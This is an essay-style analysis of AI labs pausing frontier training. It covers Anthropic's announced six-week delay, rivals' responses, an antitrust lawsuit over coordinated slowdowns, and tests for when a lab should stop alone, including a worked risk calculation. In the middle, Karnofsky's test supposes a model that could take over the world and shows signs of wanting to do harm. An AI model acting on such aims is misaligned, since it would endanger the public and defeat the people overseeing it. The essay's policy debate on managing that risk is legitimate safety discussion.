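On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This went further than the February policy seemed to require. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no accident had prompted the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

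Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every lab wait 60 to 90 days. This combination makes sense for a lab worried about its rivals, since the lab accepts a short delay on its own and offers to accept a much longer one if every other lab has to as well.

*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. These are good objections, but *Same Song, New Ticker* still argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already told investors about a delay in October, and a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

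The delay was also a small test of how rivals respond when one lab holds back. Within hours, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their proposal for shared limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact. These responses were more encouraging than the laughter Karnofsky worried about, but none that Ya Libnan describes included a matching delay.

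### Whether labs may agree to slow down

A binding agreement between competitors to produce less, enforced by inspectors, would also resemble a cartel. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in California. Huamani reports that they argue Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies on the same day were part of an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' letter from July as an early sign of coordination.

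Four executives say publicly that slower development would be better, but none has named an amount or a date, so it isn't obvious that they have agreed to anything. A proper conditional commitment would specify both, which would make it more useful but legally riskier. Good intentions might not protect the labs, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports that American competition specialists fear a collective slowdown could be illegal. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be.

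The suspicion has some basis. A company that agrees with its rivals to build fewer expensive models saves a lot of money, and an established lab may welcome rules that a start-up can't afford to follow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made the second complaint about Amodei's November proposals.

Still, competition law gives a lab a much narrower excuse than it may seem. The plaintiffs don't object to a company that slows down alone or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies that ask the government for regulation. A lab that fears a lawsuit can therefore hold back alone, ask for a law that binds everyone, or ask officials to supervise its talks with rivals, as Amodei did in September. A law would also solve the problem in the two-lab game, because it is binding,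 inspectors can enforce it, and neither lab has to trust the other.

### When a lab should stop alone

Amodei considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely. That condition is very demanding. A surgeon may believe that a safe operation is possible and still have to stop because the lights have gone out. Likewise, a lab can think that someone could build AI safely, given time, and know that it isn't doing so now.

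Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, has proposed a better test with three cases. If a lab has strong evidence that its model isn't trying to do harm, he sees no good reason to pause, however capable the model is. If the model could do unlimited harm and shows concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. In the middle case, where the model might be able to take over the world and might want to, he would ask what a pause would accomplish, which depends on how governments and other companies would react.

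In the second case Karnofsky doesn't ask what rivals are doing, and this seems right. A lab that can't control its own model has a duty not to run it, just as a driver whose brakes have failed has to pull over even if other cars have bad brakes too.

When a lab is unsure how its rivals would respond, the case for stopping depends on how likely they are to take the decision seriously. Suppose the five labs' joint risk is 9.6%. If one lab stops and the others ignore it, more reckless companies take its place and the joint risk rises to 10.5%. If the others take the decision seriously, all five slow down, each lab's risk falls to 0.5%, and the joint risk falls to about 2.5%. Stopping then lowers the expected risk as long as the chance of being taken seriously is more than about one in nine. Managers who expect to be laughed at would need to be quite confident of that to justify continuing on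 those grounds.

Managers also have a financial interest in expecting a pause to fail, so Karnofsky's test would be safer if the burden of proof were on the lab. In doubtful cases, the lab should have to show that continuing makes people safer, because the public bears the risk while the lab decides.

A lab that passes this test may still not need to lead the race. Amodei's main argument for staying in it is that a successful lab's good practices spread to its competitors. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a lab can set an example without leading, though less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi uses this admission to argue that a lab could have much of the good influence from second place. Such a lab would have a duty to the people its rivals might harm to slow down, even if it had no duty to leave the race.

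Carlsmith thinks Anthropic might one day have to leave the race on its own, and perhaps turn entirely to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He didn't say what would show that it was time to leave. On the arguments so far, a lab should leave when it can no longer show that its presence in the race lowers the total risk. It should leave sooner if its departure would probably persuade others to stop, because leaving could then do more good than staying.

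A lab can pause without leaving the race for good. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the pause is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a slowdown in one country probably wouldn't be enough.

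Lifland's proposal concerns AI development as a whole, but a single lab could follow the same sequence by stopping for a fixed period, publishing the terms on which it would stay stopped, and resuming only if too few rivals accepted them. Rivals might wait for the period to end while the lab lost ground. But a lab with a lead of a few months could pause for a few weeks and still be ahead, and it would then have some evidence of what its rivals would do instead of a guess.
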